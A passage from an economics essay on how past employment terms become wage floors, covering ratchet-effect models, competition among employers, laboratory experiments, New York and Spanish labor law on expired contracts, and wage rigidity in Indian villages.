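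Using the inefficient version works only when the parties disagree moderately. If the keen party gained 2 from efficient support in normal times, the inefficient version would have to be worse by more than 2 before that party agreed to repeal it, and the reluctant party would then no longer accept it. If the keen party disliked efficient support in normal times, it would agree to repeal that support, so the worse version would be unnecessary. Conditions must also be likely enough to change. If the crisis had a 90% chance of continuing, the reluctant party would accept efficient support immediately.

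Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why governments regulate pollution with technology standards even though economists recommend taxes. They quote a conservative commentator who warned that a carbon tax would probably be "a one-way door". They also cite evidence that spending cuts made to repair public finances last longer than tax increases. This fits the model if spending cuts are the more efficient remedy, as some studies find, but economists still dispute this.

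Inefficient policies aren't always easier to remove than efficient ones. Austen-Smith and colleagues mention an argument by Baldursson and von der Fehr that a party opposed to environmental regulation may prefer pollution quotas, because quotas work like property rights and so will be hard for later governments to tighten.

### What carries over to employment

The result on leaving in stages applies most directly to firms. Workers offered voluntary redundancy have private information about their prospects, and they may wait if they expect a better offer next year. When the firm can dismiss workers without their consent, gradual cuts create a different problem, which *Downsizing, Job Insecurity, and Firm Reputation* (Jeon and Shapiro, 2004) studies. Workers who expect further layoffs put less effort into their jobs and more into looking for others, so the firm has to pay the remaining workers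 more to keep them working hard. It may therefore cut more jobs at once than it needs to, so that those who stay feel safe.

In Jeon and Shapiro's model, a single large cut is more likely when laid-off workers can easily find other jobs, because insecure workers then have more reason to search. This result does not depend on workers' private types. Jeon and Shapiro report that about two-thirds of firms that lay off workers do so again the following year, but that figure alone can't show whether those firms were saving on exit payments or had more bad news.

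The other results are less likely in a workplace because a firm can often raise wages when it asks for a change that workers dislike. In the industry example, the reluctant party would accept efficient support if it could later pay the keen party 0.5 to agree to a repeal. Its expected gain would then be 1 + ½ − ¼ = 1.25. Player 1 could similarly turn the rejected offer of 0.5 and 0.2 into an equal split by paying 0.15 to player 2.

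How much the firm needs to pay depends on who can block the change. Anesi and Bowen (2018), in *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules*, study a committee that decides whether to try a risky reform and when to abandon it. If no member has a veto, the committee can reach the efficient decision if it can redistribute even a small part of the gains. If someone has a veto, the committee must be able to redistribute more. A firm whose workers each have their own floor faces the harder case, because each worker can veto changes to their own terms.

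The political models are therefore more relevant when pay is fixed, as it was for the child-protection investigators and is in Valenzuela-Stookey's model of tasks. Workers might refuse a well-designed new shift pattern during a rush but accept a clumsy one, because the firm would want to drop the clumsy one once the rush ended.

Even with flexible pay, the firm may not know how much a worker needs to be paid to accept a reform. Workers have private types in Dewatripont and Roland's model, but everyone's preferences are common knowledge in the models of Buisseret and Bernhardt, Acharya and Ortner, and Austen-Smith and colleagues. Nobody earns an information rent in those three models, so the models can't explain why a firm would distort output to keep rents low.

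In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, the reasons for holding back also depend on changes of power. If the same radical and the same moderate were sure to meet again, the radical would propose 2 now and keep it. With employment contracts, the same firm usually makes the offers every year, and demand changes instead. The forward-looking firm in the running example holds back because it will itself have to pay for today's concession when demand falls. A manager who expects to leave is more like the radical who expects deadlock, and has good reason to take what is available now and leave the consequences to a successor.

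The threat of switching majorities doesn't work against individual rights, because the firm can't use the votes of groups A and C to cut group B's terms if each type of worker has its own floor. The firm might be able to do this under a single union contract that covers everyone, stays in force until both sides replace it, and needs only a majority of members to approve changes. Unlike a single worker, a union can also turn down a small improvement now because accepting it would weaken its position in the next round.

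## When rival employers set the outside option

So far, workers who turn down the firm's offer have either become unemployed or stayed on their old terms. Many could also go to another employer. If rivals bid for experienced workers, a firm that has learned who is low-cost can't use that knowledge to cut their pay, so low-cost workers lose their reason to hide their type. How rival bids affect the ratchet on rents depends on whether workers compare this year's offer with what rivals pay now or with what their own firm gave them last year.

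### Rivals who know nothing about the worker

*The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and MacLeod, 1992) shows that competition for older workers lets firms use efficient piece rates. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) points out that this works even if other employers never see what the worker produced in the first job.

In the running example (s = 5, two years), suppose rivals with the same technology compete for workers before the second year. A rival can offer to pay workers the full value of what they produce, which is 5q − q²/2 for q units. A low-cost worker would make 4 units for 12 and have 8 left after costs. A high-cost worker would make 3 units for 10.5 and have 4.5 left. The rival breaks even on both, so it needs to measure output but doesn't need to know which type it has hired.

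A low-cost worker can therefore get 8 in the second year, whatever they did in the first. Their first employer can't push them below that, so they gain nothing by hiding their low cost. The firm can then offer its usual one-year menu in the first year. If firms also compete for new workers, they pay the full value of output from the start, and both types produce efficiently.

Competition still removes the low-cost worker's reason to hide their type even if moving is fairly expensive. If changing jobs costs a worker 2, the first employer can leave everyone with 2 less than rivals offer. But both types lose the same 2, so knowing who is low-cost doesn't help the employer. Hiding becomes worthwhile only when moving costs more than 5, because the low-cost worker would then get less than 3 by leaving but could get 3 by passing as high-cost.

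This protection depends on the worker's advantage being useful to other employers. Kanemoto and MacLeod contrast their result with Robert Gibbons's 1987 finding that no piece-rate contract is efficient when the firm doesn't know how difficult the job is. Suppose all workers are equally able, but some have machines that are easier to run. A rival wouldn't pay extra for someone who used to have an easy machine, so the current employer can take back the gain, and the worker has a reason to hide how easy the machine is. A fruit picker's speed, by contrast, is useful on any farm. Kanemoto and MacLeod suggest that this difference may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less popular in manufacturing.

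If rivals do see past output, workers have a reason to look productive. Charness and colleagues note that in models of such "career concerns", people can work too hard early in their careers.

### When workers compete for jobs

Competition among workers can also stop them from hiding that they are low-cost, although they don't benefit from this competition. Suppose no rival is hiring, but the firm can replace anyone in the second year with a new worker, who is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost. The firm expects to earn 5 from a new worker but only 4.5 from one it knows is high-cost, so it replaces everyone who picked the smaller contract. A low-cost worker who hid would lose the job and the second-year rent of 3 that made hiding worthwhile.

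If replacing a worker costs the firm more than 0.5, it keeps its high-cost workers and the reason to hide returns.

### An experiment with competition on either side

Charness and colleagues tested both kinds of competition with 159 participants in nine laboratory sessions in France. Participants played either firms or talented workers, while computers played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), most participants revealed their type even when it hurt them, perhaps because the game was complicated. Charness and colleagues therefore kept their game simple.

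Each firm owned a food stand and rented it to a worker, who kept the revenue after paying the fee. In the first stage the fee was always 15. A talented worker earned 35 by producing a high output, or 22.5 by producing the low output that less talented workers chose. The firm saw the output and then set a fee of 30 or 66 for the second stage, which counted for twice as much. A talented worker who hid their talent by producing the low output and then paid the low fee earned 92.5 in total, while one who produced the high output and then paid the high fee earned 69.

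Participants played this game 20 times with changing partners. In three sessions, each worker dealt with only one firm per game. In three others, each worker could choose between two firms, and only the first-stage employer saw the worker's output. In the last three, each firm could choose between two workers.

| Treatment | Talented workers who hid | Firms charging the high fee after high output | Talented worker's average earnings | Firm's average earnings |
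|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 61% | 92% | 80.2 | 47.1 |
| Two firms per worker | 0% | 30% | 103.8 | 22.6 |
| Two workers per firm | 12% | 94% | 43.7 | 51.2 |

Workers without competition hid on purpose. In practice rounds with no second stage, they chose the low output only 4% of the time.

Competition between two firms for each worker protected talented workers, because the rival hadn't seen their output. It had to assume a one-in-three chance that a worker was talented, so it did better charging the low fee, which either type would accept. The first employer then had to match that fee. Some firms charged the high fee anyway, but workers who had revealed their talent got at least one low-fee offer 97% of the time.

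Workers might have done worse if the rival had been better informed. If both firms had known that a worker was talented, both charging 66 would also have been an equilibrium, because a 50% chance of earning 66 is worth more than earning 30 for certain. This is partly because only two fees were allowed. Otherwise, either firm could have charged slightly less than the other.

When two workers competed for each job, firms exploited almost everyone who revealed talent, but workers still did not gain by hiding it. In theory, a firm that sees low output should turn to the other worker first and charge the low fee. In practice, firms switched workers only 37% of the time after low output, and charged the high fee 46% of the time. At those rates, a talented worker who had a job in the first stage could expect to earn about 62 in total by hiding talent and about 69 by producing more.

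The experiment included only 39 human workers, and one person accounted for 11 of the 19 cases of hiding when workers competed. But the difference between treatments was large and consistent across sessions. Talented workers hid at least 52% of the time in every session without competition and at most 27% of the time in every session with it.

Charness and colleagues suggest that more competitive labor markets may help explain why American employers use more incentive pay than they once did. They don't test this, and real labor markets offer less choice than their laboratory did. Stratton cites substantial evidence that workers face a limited set of employers and that outside options seldom arise.

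### Pay that follows the market up but not down

Rivals can also create a pattern that looks like the ratchet on rents. In the model in *A Theory of Wage Dynamics* (Harris and Holmstrom, 1982), neither the firm nor the worker knows the worker's ability, and both learn about it from the worker's output. Workers dislike risk, so they want pay that doesn't depend on what the firm learns. The firm doesn't mind risk and can commit to a contract, but workers can leave at any time. As a result, pay never falls, and it rises only when a worker's market value exceeds it.

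Mukoyama (2005), in *Models of Wage Dynamics*, gives a short proof. The firm must break even on average over the whole contract. At every later date, the worker's expected future pay must at least equal their expected future output, or a rival could offer more.

Suppose a contract cut pay after a bad result. The firm could instead pay a little less the year before and a little more after the bad result, at the same average cost. The worker would prefer the steadier pay and have more reason to stay, so the best contract never includes a cut. The firm can't smooth out raises in the same way, because paying more now and less later would give workers a reason to leave.

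For example, suppose a worker attempts one project a year for three years. A success earns the firm 132 and a failure earns nothing. The worker's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and nobody discounts the future. The expected chance of success starts at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two, and falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two.

In the third year, a rival would pay the worker's expected output, so the firm pays either that or last year's pay, whichever is higher. A worker who succeeds in the first year must expect at least 2 × 88 = 176 over the next two years. The firm can provide this with a second-year pay of w, where

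w + ⅔ × 99 + ⅓ × w = 176,

so w = 82.5. Working back to the first year, the firm breaks even if it starts everyone at 54.

| Worker's record | Year | Expected output | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 66 | 54 |
| Success | 2 | 88 | 82.5 |
| Failure | 2 | 44 | 54 |
| Success, success | 3 | 99 | 99 |
| Success, failure | 3 | 66 | 82.5 |
| Failure, success | 3 | 66 | 66 |
| Failure, failure | 3 | 33 | 54 |

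The 12 that the firm keeps in the first year is an insurance premium. Half the workers fail in their first year, and the firm expects to lose 24 on each of them over the next two years. A firm that started everyone at 66 and still never cut pay would lose 22 per worker.

The order of results affects pay in the third year. A worker who succeeds and then fails earns 82.5, while one who fails and then succeeds earns 66, although their expected output is the same. Average pay rises over the three years from 54 to 68.25 to 75.75, while average output stays at 66. Harris and Holmstrom offer this as a reason why experienced workers may earn more than equally productive beginners.

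In Harris and Holmstrom's model, the market sets the floor. A successful worker gets a raise because rivals would pay more, and no firm could prevent that by having paid less the year before. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model of changing workloads, the floor comes from the firm's own past menu, so the firm can keep next year's floor down by conceding less today. Another difference is that Harris and Holmstrom's workers have no private information.

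If pay follows the market up but not down, it should reflect the best labor market since the worker was hired, not just current conditions. Using American survey data, Beaudry and DiNardo (1991) found that contracts with free movement between jobs explained the links between pay and past labor market conditions better than either a market that resets pay continually or contracts with costly movement. Economists have since disputed this interpretation, partly because workers may find better-suited jobs when employers are hiring a lot.

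### Competing firms with the same menu

Valenzuela-Stookey also adds competition to his model of tasks and machines. Many firms sell completed tasks at market prices. They take the wage for each group of workers as given, so they can compete for workers only through the tasks they assign. A worker accepts a job only if it is at least as good as rivals' jobs and unemployment. Each firm must keep workloads below the same ceiling as before.

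His Theorem 3 shows that if unemployment is unattractive enough, competing firms can end up offering the same menus as a single firm. Suppose all of a firm's rivals offer the single-firm menu. That menu is the most profitable one that respects the workload ceiling, and by offering it the firm matches its rivals, so it has no reason to offer anything else.

Each firm must also want to hire everyone. Valenzuela-Stookey therefore sets each group's wage equal to the value of the work that its least valuable member does. In the task-swap example, the first menu gave half the workers 25 units of B and the rest 10 units of each task. If a unit of either task is worth 1, the wage is 20 and the firm makes a profit of 5 on each worker who does only B. If a unit of B is as burdensome as losing 0.5 in pay, workers with the heaviest workload, equivalent to 25 units of B, are left with 7.5, so unemployment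 must be worth no more than that.

Valenzuela-Stookey concludes that private information, not a single firm's market power, drives his results. But competition in his model is limited, because each firm has a fixed set of workers, whom it can lose by offering worse terms than its rivals, and can't attract more by offering better ones. If it could, it would hire other firms' specialists to do 24 units of B at the fixed wage of 20, and make a profit of 4 on each. Firms would keep outbidding each other until specialists did only 20 units of B, and would then gain nothing from specialisation.

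The theorem also describes only the equilibrium with the lowest production cost. There can be others, because a firm that must match its rivals can't raise workloads on its own. Suppose every firm moved to the menu with 22.5 units of B while A was less valuable, and A then recovered. Every firm would earn more if they all went back to 25 units, but a firm that did so alone would lose its specialists. The lighter workload could therefore last even if workers had no right to keep it.

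### Does competition make myopia more plausible?

Valenzuela-Stookey says in a footnote that the assumption of myopia is "much more palatable" when firms compete. The likely reason is that one firm among many has little effect on what workers can get elsewhere. He doesn't work out a model in which competing firms' past menus set later floors.

This is a good reason for a firm to ignore its effect on rivals' current offers. But those offers don't have to create a ratchet. If demand falls, rivals can make less generous offers too, which worsens workers' outside options. The ratchet appears only if firms keep matching each other's old menus, as in the example with 22.5 units of B. In that case, no firm could prevent it by looking ahead.

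If workers instead have a right to their own past terms, competition doesn't justify myopia, because each firm still sets its own workers' floor, however many rivals it has. The same is true if workers resist heavier workloads because of what they are used to, since people mostly get used to their own jobs rather than the average job in their industry. Valenzuela-Stookey gives this kind of resistance as the reason for letting the ceiling move.

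His defence works better if past terms across the whole industry set the floor. Return to the case in which demand is 5 this year and 4 next year, and both years count equally. Suppose each of n identical firms has its own workers, who can insist next year on the average rent that firms in the industry paid this year. A firm that raises its rent by 1 now raises next year's floor by only 1/n. It therefore behaves as if next year mattered only 1/n as much, and pays a rent of

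(2 + 1/n)/(1 + 1/n).

| Number of firms | Low-cost worker's rent | Each firm's two-year profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.375 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 7.361 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 7.291 |
| Very many | 2 | 7.25 |

With very many firms, the result is the same as if all of them were myopic, even though each looks ahead. They would all earn more if they all conceded less in the good year, but each firm would bear the whole cost of its own restraint and get only 1/n of the benefit.

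An industry-wide collective agreement could create this kind of shared floor. But if the employers negotiate it together, they can also plan together, and would then choose a rent of 1.5, as a single forward-looking firm would.

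## Rules and habits that turn past terms into floors

Every model of the ratchet on rents assumes that a worker who turns down this year's offer can still have last year's terms. A law or contract can make this true by requiring the employer to honor the old terms. Without such a requirement, workers may still feel entitled to the terms they are used to, but a worker who is offered worse ones either refuses and gets nothing or accepts and puts in less effort. The floor is then only as high as the terms workers will make sacrifices to keep, and an employer can test it by making the worse offer and waiting.

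### New York's expired contracts

New York gave its public employees the right to bargain collectively in 1967 but kept a ban on strikes. *Triborough Trouble*, a history by the Empire Center, a think tank that wants to change the rules, describes a 1972 ruling by the state's Public Employment Relations Board in a dispute at the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority. The board held that when a contract expires, the employer can't change pay, hours or other terms it has to bargain over until the two sides agree on a new contract.

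Most of these employees have a salary schedule that rises with years of service, so keeping the old terms could mean either freezing each person's salary or letting each person keep moving up the schedule. In 1974 an education agency in Rockland County froze salaries when its contract expired, and the case reached the state's highest court. In *Board of Cooperative Educational Services v. New York State Public Employment Relations Board*, Judge Cooke (1977) sided with the agency, writing that automatic raises depend on constant growth or inflation and that employees who keep receiving them will be reluctant to give them up in bargaining.

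The legislature reversed this in 1982 with the Triborough Amendment. The current text, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Improper employer practices; improper employee organization practices; application* (2022), requires public employers to keep honoring "all the terms of an expired agreement" while the parties negotiate a new one. A union that strikes loses this protection.

A school district soon tested the amendment by freezing pay after its contract expired in June 1982. In *Cobleskill Central School District v. Newman* (1984), New York's Appellate Division held that the district had to pay each teacher according to their current years of service. But the district didn't have to raise the salary schedule, even though the expired contract had raised it from one year to the next, apparently to cover the cost of living.

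A bill before the New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2023), would have repealed the rule, but the rule still applied in September 2026, when Rochester's teachers had no new contract. The Rochester Teachers Association's *How to Determine Your Temporary Salary for the 2026-2027 School Year* (2026) tells members to find last year's salary on the old schedule and move down one step. A teacher who earned $74,877 last year gets $76,771 this year, a raise of 2.5%.

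In the model, the old menu is the floor, and years of service are a part of a worker's type that the employer can see. The menu stays the same while workers move along it. The district's total wage bill may hardly change if beginners replace teachers who retire from the top of the schedule. The floor is set in dollars, so a teacher at the top step loses purchasing power every year until the union negotiates a new schedule.

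The law of motion gives every type its own floor, but under the amendment the right to the old terms belongs to the union, which can accept a contract that leaves some members worse off.

The amendment also doesn't protect jobs. In 2011 New York's governor asked state workers to accept unpaid days off and other concessions. Members of the Public Employees Federation, the second-largest state union, voted the contract down. The Empire Center quotes a member who had asked, "We have Triborough … why do this to yourself?" The governor then released the names of members whose jobs he planned to cut, and a few weeks later the members accepted a slightly revised version. The firm in the running example is bound by its old menu and can't dismiss workers who have become expensive, but an employer with that power can sometimes get workers to agree to terms below the floor.

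It's unclear how much the amendment has raised wages. According to the Empire Center, automatic raises cost the state $140 million a year during the governor's wage freeze, and raises for teachers cost New York City another $150 million. The amendment's effect could be smaller than these amounts, because without it unions might have won some of the same raises later, or asked for more in other parts of the contract. PSC-CUNY, a union of university staff, argues that the amendment makes up for the ban on strikes, which would otherwise leave employers free to cut benefits once a contract expired. Fox (2012) asked New York school superintendents how well they thought the rules worked, but their opinions can't show what wages would have been without the amendment.

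New Jersey might offer a useful comparison. The state's school boards association (NJSBA) reports that for about 20 years, schools there had been unable to pay automatic raises after a contract expired. A study would have to separate the effect of this rule from the effects of the many other differences between the two states.

### Spain sets a time limit and removes it

Spain weakened a similar rule in 2012 and restored it less than ten years later. Before 2012, an expired collective agreement could stay in force indefinitely. Pastor Martínez (2014) explains that a decree in February 2012 set a limit of two years, which a law in July cut to one. Under that law, whose text Goerlich quotes, the old agreement lost its force if a year passed after one side gave notice with no new agreement or arbitration award. Any higher-level agreement, such as one for the whole industry, then applied instead.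 The parties could still agree on a different rule.

The limit therefore meant that, after a year, the industry agreement set the floor instead of the firm's own expired agreement. Suppose demand in the running example falls from 5 to 4, and the expired agreement entitles low-cost workers to a rent of 2. If the industry agreement gives them only 1, the firm can cut their rent to 1 after a year, which is what it would choose with no floor. Because the rent it agreed to earlier no longer binds it, the firm also has less reason to hold down rents in good years.

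Many employers and unions didn't want the one-year limit. Graduados Sociales, a Spanish professional body for labor advisers, examined 200 agreements signed after the law took effect, covering about 4.4 million workers. Only five expressly adopted the new default of letting the terms lapse after one year. But the sample leaves out firms where talks failed, which is where the limit would matter most.

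The courts also limited its effect. When an agreement at a company in the Balearic Islands reached the limit in July 2013, the company split that month's pay into two periods, before and after the agreement lapsed (Laboral Social). A union sued, and Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, had to decide whether the old agreement was still in force. Beltrán de Heredia Ruiz (2022) uses the term *contractualización* for the idea that the terms of a lapsed agreement become part of each worker's own contract. Workers then have an individual right to their old terms, as in the models of enforceable contracts. Someone hired after the agreement lapsed would have no such right.

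In December 2021 the government reached a deal with the main unions and employers' federations, and the decree that followed brought back indefinite continuation. In the preamble, the government blamed earlier reforms for an unprecedented rise in legal uncertainty (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). *La utraactividad indefinida. Aspectos relevantes tras la reciente reforma laboral* (2022) notes that the parties can still agree on their own rules for what happens when an agreement ends, so Spanish law decides only if they don't. In New York, the employer needs the union's consent to end any of the old terms.

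### Fixed and moving baselines

Governments sometimes give similar guarantees to organizations. A hold-harmless clause in school funding typically promises that no school will lose money when the funding formula changes. Baron and colleagues cite Dinerstein and Smith (2021) on these clauses and group them with union contracts as cases where a reform is not allowed to leave anyone worse off.

Such a clause creates a ratchet if it guarantees the previous year's budget, but not if it guarantees the pre-reform budget. Suppose a formula pays $10,000 per pupil, and a school has 500 pupils in the year before the reform, then 550, then 500 again. If the clause guarantees the pre-reform budget, the school gets $5 million, then $5.5 million, then $5 million. If it guarantees the previous year's budget, the school still gets $5.5 million in the third year, so the temporary gain becomes permanent.

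The same distinction applies to workers. The baseline in the child-protection study is fixed at the old rotation, while the one under the Triborough Amendment moves with each new contract, because the employer has to continue the terms of the most recent one.

School budgets also show that a ratchet can arise without private information. The government knows how many pupils each school has, but if budgets could never fall, it would still have a reason to keep them down in a good year.

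### Protecting only current workers

An employer that can't lower its current workers' terms can offer less to new ones. In Bedford, north of New York City, the school board and the teachers' union reportedly reached a tentative agreement to end automatic raises only for newly hired teachers. In *One Small Step*, Hoefer of the Empire Center praises both sides for the agreement, although the details weren't yet public.

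A cut that applies only to future teachers is easier to agree on than a general cut because future teachers aren't yet union members and can't vote. But the new teachers will eventually outnumber the old ones, and may then press the union to get them the terms the older teachers kept.

In 2009 New York passed a law requiring newly hired police and firefighters to contribute to their pensions, except those whose collective agreement was "in effect" and offered a free plan. Yonkers's agreement with its firefighters had expired that June, but the Triborough Amendment kept its terms going, so the union claimed that new firefighters could still join the free plan. At the hearing before the New York Court of Appeals (2013), the judges questioned the lawyers about whether an expired agreement was still "in effect".

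The majority decided that it wasn't. They were concerned that a union could refuse to sign a new contract to keep free pensions for new members. Chief Judge Lippman disagreed, arguing in *City of Yonkers v. Yonkers Fire Fighters, Local 628* that the amendment keeps every term in effect, and that a union would only harm itself by putting off new contracts forever to protect new members' pensions. When the legislature cut pensions for new workers again in 2012, it limited the exception to agreements that were "unexpired".

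The same expired agreement therefore protected current firefighters but not new ones. Neither case shows whether the employer had conceded more to current workers because it expected that it could offer new ones less.

### A minimum wage that outlasts its removal

Workers may defend past terms even when no law gives them a right to do so. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006) tested this in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, a laboratory experiment with 240 students in Zurich. In each period, a firm met three workers and offered a single wage. The first worker hired was worth 390 points to the firm, the second 350 and the third 260. Before seeing the offer, each worker stated a reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept. Workers who turned down an offer earned nothing, so those who cared only about money should have accepted almost any wage.

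In five sessions, firms could pay whatever they liked for 15 periods and had to pay at least 220 for the next 15. In the other five, the minimum applied first and the experimenters then removed it. The "before" and "after" figures therefore compare different people, workers who had never had a minimum wage and workers who had just lost one.

| Points | Before the minimum | While it applied | After its removal |
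|---|---|---|---|
| Average reservation wage | 145 | 223 | 157 |
| Median reservation wage in each period, averaged | 162 | 226 | 188 |
| Average wage paid | 188 | 238 | 213 |

The average reservation wage was only slightly higher after the minimum than before it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The share of workers asking for at least 200 rose from 28% to 52%, but more workers were also willing to accept almost nothing. The difference in medians was significant, and it mattered more to firms than the difference in averages because they rarely met a worker who would accept a very low wage.

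Some employers outside the laboratory have faced a similar problem. Falk and colleagues cite a survey of American fast-food restaurants that were allowed to pay teenagers less than the minimum wage but chose not to. 62% of their managers believed they couldn't attract qualified teenagers at the lower rate, although most of these restaurants had hired people for less than the new minimum before it rose.

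Higher reservation wages explain only part of the difference in pay. Given what workers would accept, the most profitable wage was on average only 7 points higher after the minimum than before it, but the wages firms paid were 26 points higher. Firms may have become used to high wages too.

The minimum raised wages by 50 points, and about half of that increase remained after its removal. The law of motion assumes that all of it would remain, which greatly affects how often a floor matters. Suppose workers in the running example insist on only half their previous rent. After a year with demand of 5, low-cost workers would have a floor of 1. The firm would choose to pay them at least that much unless demand fell below 4, so the drop from 5 to 4 would no longer cost it money.

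Even a wage guideline with no legal force can affect the wages workers will accept. In two further sessions, the experimenters announced a guideline wage of 220 that firms were free to ignore. The average reservation wage rose from 115 to 154, and the average wage paid rose from 175 to 206. Some of the effect of a minimum wage may therefore come from the suggestion that 220 is fair.

This experiment comes closer than the legal cases to the models with private types. Firms couldn't see any worker's reservation wage, so they paid some workers more than they would have accepted. But each firm offered the same wage and job to all three workers, so workers had no menu to choose from and firms couldn't distort one contract to make another less attractive. The experimenters also imposed the high wages, whereas in a ratchet on rents the firm creates the floor itself.

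The effect of a minimum wage on reservation wages may fade in real labor markets. Addis, in *Behavioral and Experimental Perspectives on the Minimum Wage Debate*, reviews two decades of research and concludes from laboratory work that a minimum wage can raise reservation wages durably. But Fedorets and Shupe, in *Great expectations*, find that minimum wage laws raise the reservation wages of low-paid workers only temporarily. The laboratory sessions ran for about two hours, too short to tell how long a sense of entitlement lasts.

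### Wages after a good monsoon

Villages in India provide a test over years instead of hours. Farm laborers usually work under contracts of one to three days, few belong to unions, and employers largely ignore minimum wage laws. No law stops a farmer from paying less this year than last.

Kaur (2019), in *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets*, uses rainfall to study what happens when demand for labor rises and then falls back. A good monsoon makes farm work more productive that year but doesn't directly affect productivity the next, and one year's rain doesn't help predict the next year's. Kaur can therefore compare districts that have the same rain this year but had different rain last year. The data cover about 600 districts from 1956 to 2009. A good year is among the district's wettest fifth, and a drought year is among its driest fifth.

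The table gives estimates from the 2014 version of the paper, in which Kaur describes the results in detail. Each estimate compares a case with an ordinary year that didn't follow a good one.

| Last year | This year | Daily wage | Days of farm work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Good | 4.3% higher | 8.3% higher |
| Not good | Drought | No clear change | 5.4% lower |
| Good | Ordinary | 3.7% higher | 6–7% lower |
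| Good | Drought | No fall | 14.6% lower |

Wages rise in a good year, and most of the increase remains the next year, after the extra demand has gone. Farmers respond by hiring less, so a good year reduces the following year's farm employment by about 9% on average. Landless laborers lose the most work, about 11%. People with small plots find less paid work on other farms and spend more time working their own plots.

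Other explanations fit less well. If a good monsoon left the soil in better condition, farmers would want more workers the next year, but they hire fewer. If workers moved away after a good year, labor would be scarcer and wages higher, but Kaur finds no sign of extra migration. Neither explanation would account for why Kaur can no longer detect any effect of last year's good rain on wages when prices rise by more than 6% a year. Farmers can then cut the real wage without paying fewer rupees, as in Elsby's model of restrained raises.

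Kaur could test the role of inflation only for wages. The wage estimates come from 240 districts between 1956 and 1987. The employment figures come from a few national surveys between 1982 and 2009, which cover too few levels of inflation for the same test.

To find out why wages don't fall, Kaur asked 396 laborers and employers in 34 villages how fair they found various decisions. Sixty-three percent said it was unfair for a farmer to raise pay to attract workers at a busy time and then return it to its old level. When a drought led to a real wage cut of 5%, the answers depended on how the farmer made the cut.

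| How the farmer cuts real pay by 5% | Share calling it unfair |
|---|---|
| Pays 5% less, with no inflation | 64% |
| Pays the same, with 5% inflation | 38% |
| Pays 5% more, with 10% inflation | 9% |

Forty percent of respondents said a worker in financial trouble would put in less effort than usual if a farmer offered him less than the going rate. Only 1% said so if the farmer offered the going rate. People may behave differently when their own money is at stake, but the answers match what happens to wages.

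In Kaur's model, farmers don't limit raises to keep next year's wage floor low, because workers compare their pay with the average wage in the village, and each farm is too small to affect that average. When very many firms share one floor like this, each acts as if it were myopic. Kaur cites earlier fieldwork which found that village employers don't collude to hold wages down.

The study therefore gives good evidence that past pay can become a floor without any legal protection, and that this floor reduces employment. According to the American Economic Association's *Sticky wages and recessions* (2019), Kaur came to think that rigid wages aren't necessarily bad for workers, even though they cause unemployment. People who keep their jobs are paid more, and farmers can't use a drought to push wages down.

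But sticky wages don't show that workers are keeping an information rent. Workers in Kaur's model differ in how burdensome they find the work, but farmers pay everyone the same daily wage and don't offer a menu of contracts to separate them. A wage floor would work the same way even if farmers knew how burdensome each worker found the work.

The fall in employment suggests that the ratchet in these villages differs from the one in the running example. In that example, low-cost workers are entitled to a total gain rather than a rate per unit, and this floor leads a myopic firm to ask high-cost workers for *more* output than it otherwise would. A village farmer has to pay the old wage for every extra day of work, so the floor raises the cost of each day and the farmer hires labor for fewer days.

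Evidence of a ratchet on information rents would have to come from employers that offer their workers a choice of workloads at different levels of pay. If the ratchet exists, the most productive workers should keep their gains after a boom, and the contract meant for less productive workers should require more work than it would have without the boom. Neither the laboratory firms nor the village farms offered such a choice, and the legal cases contain no data on how workers' output changed.
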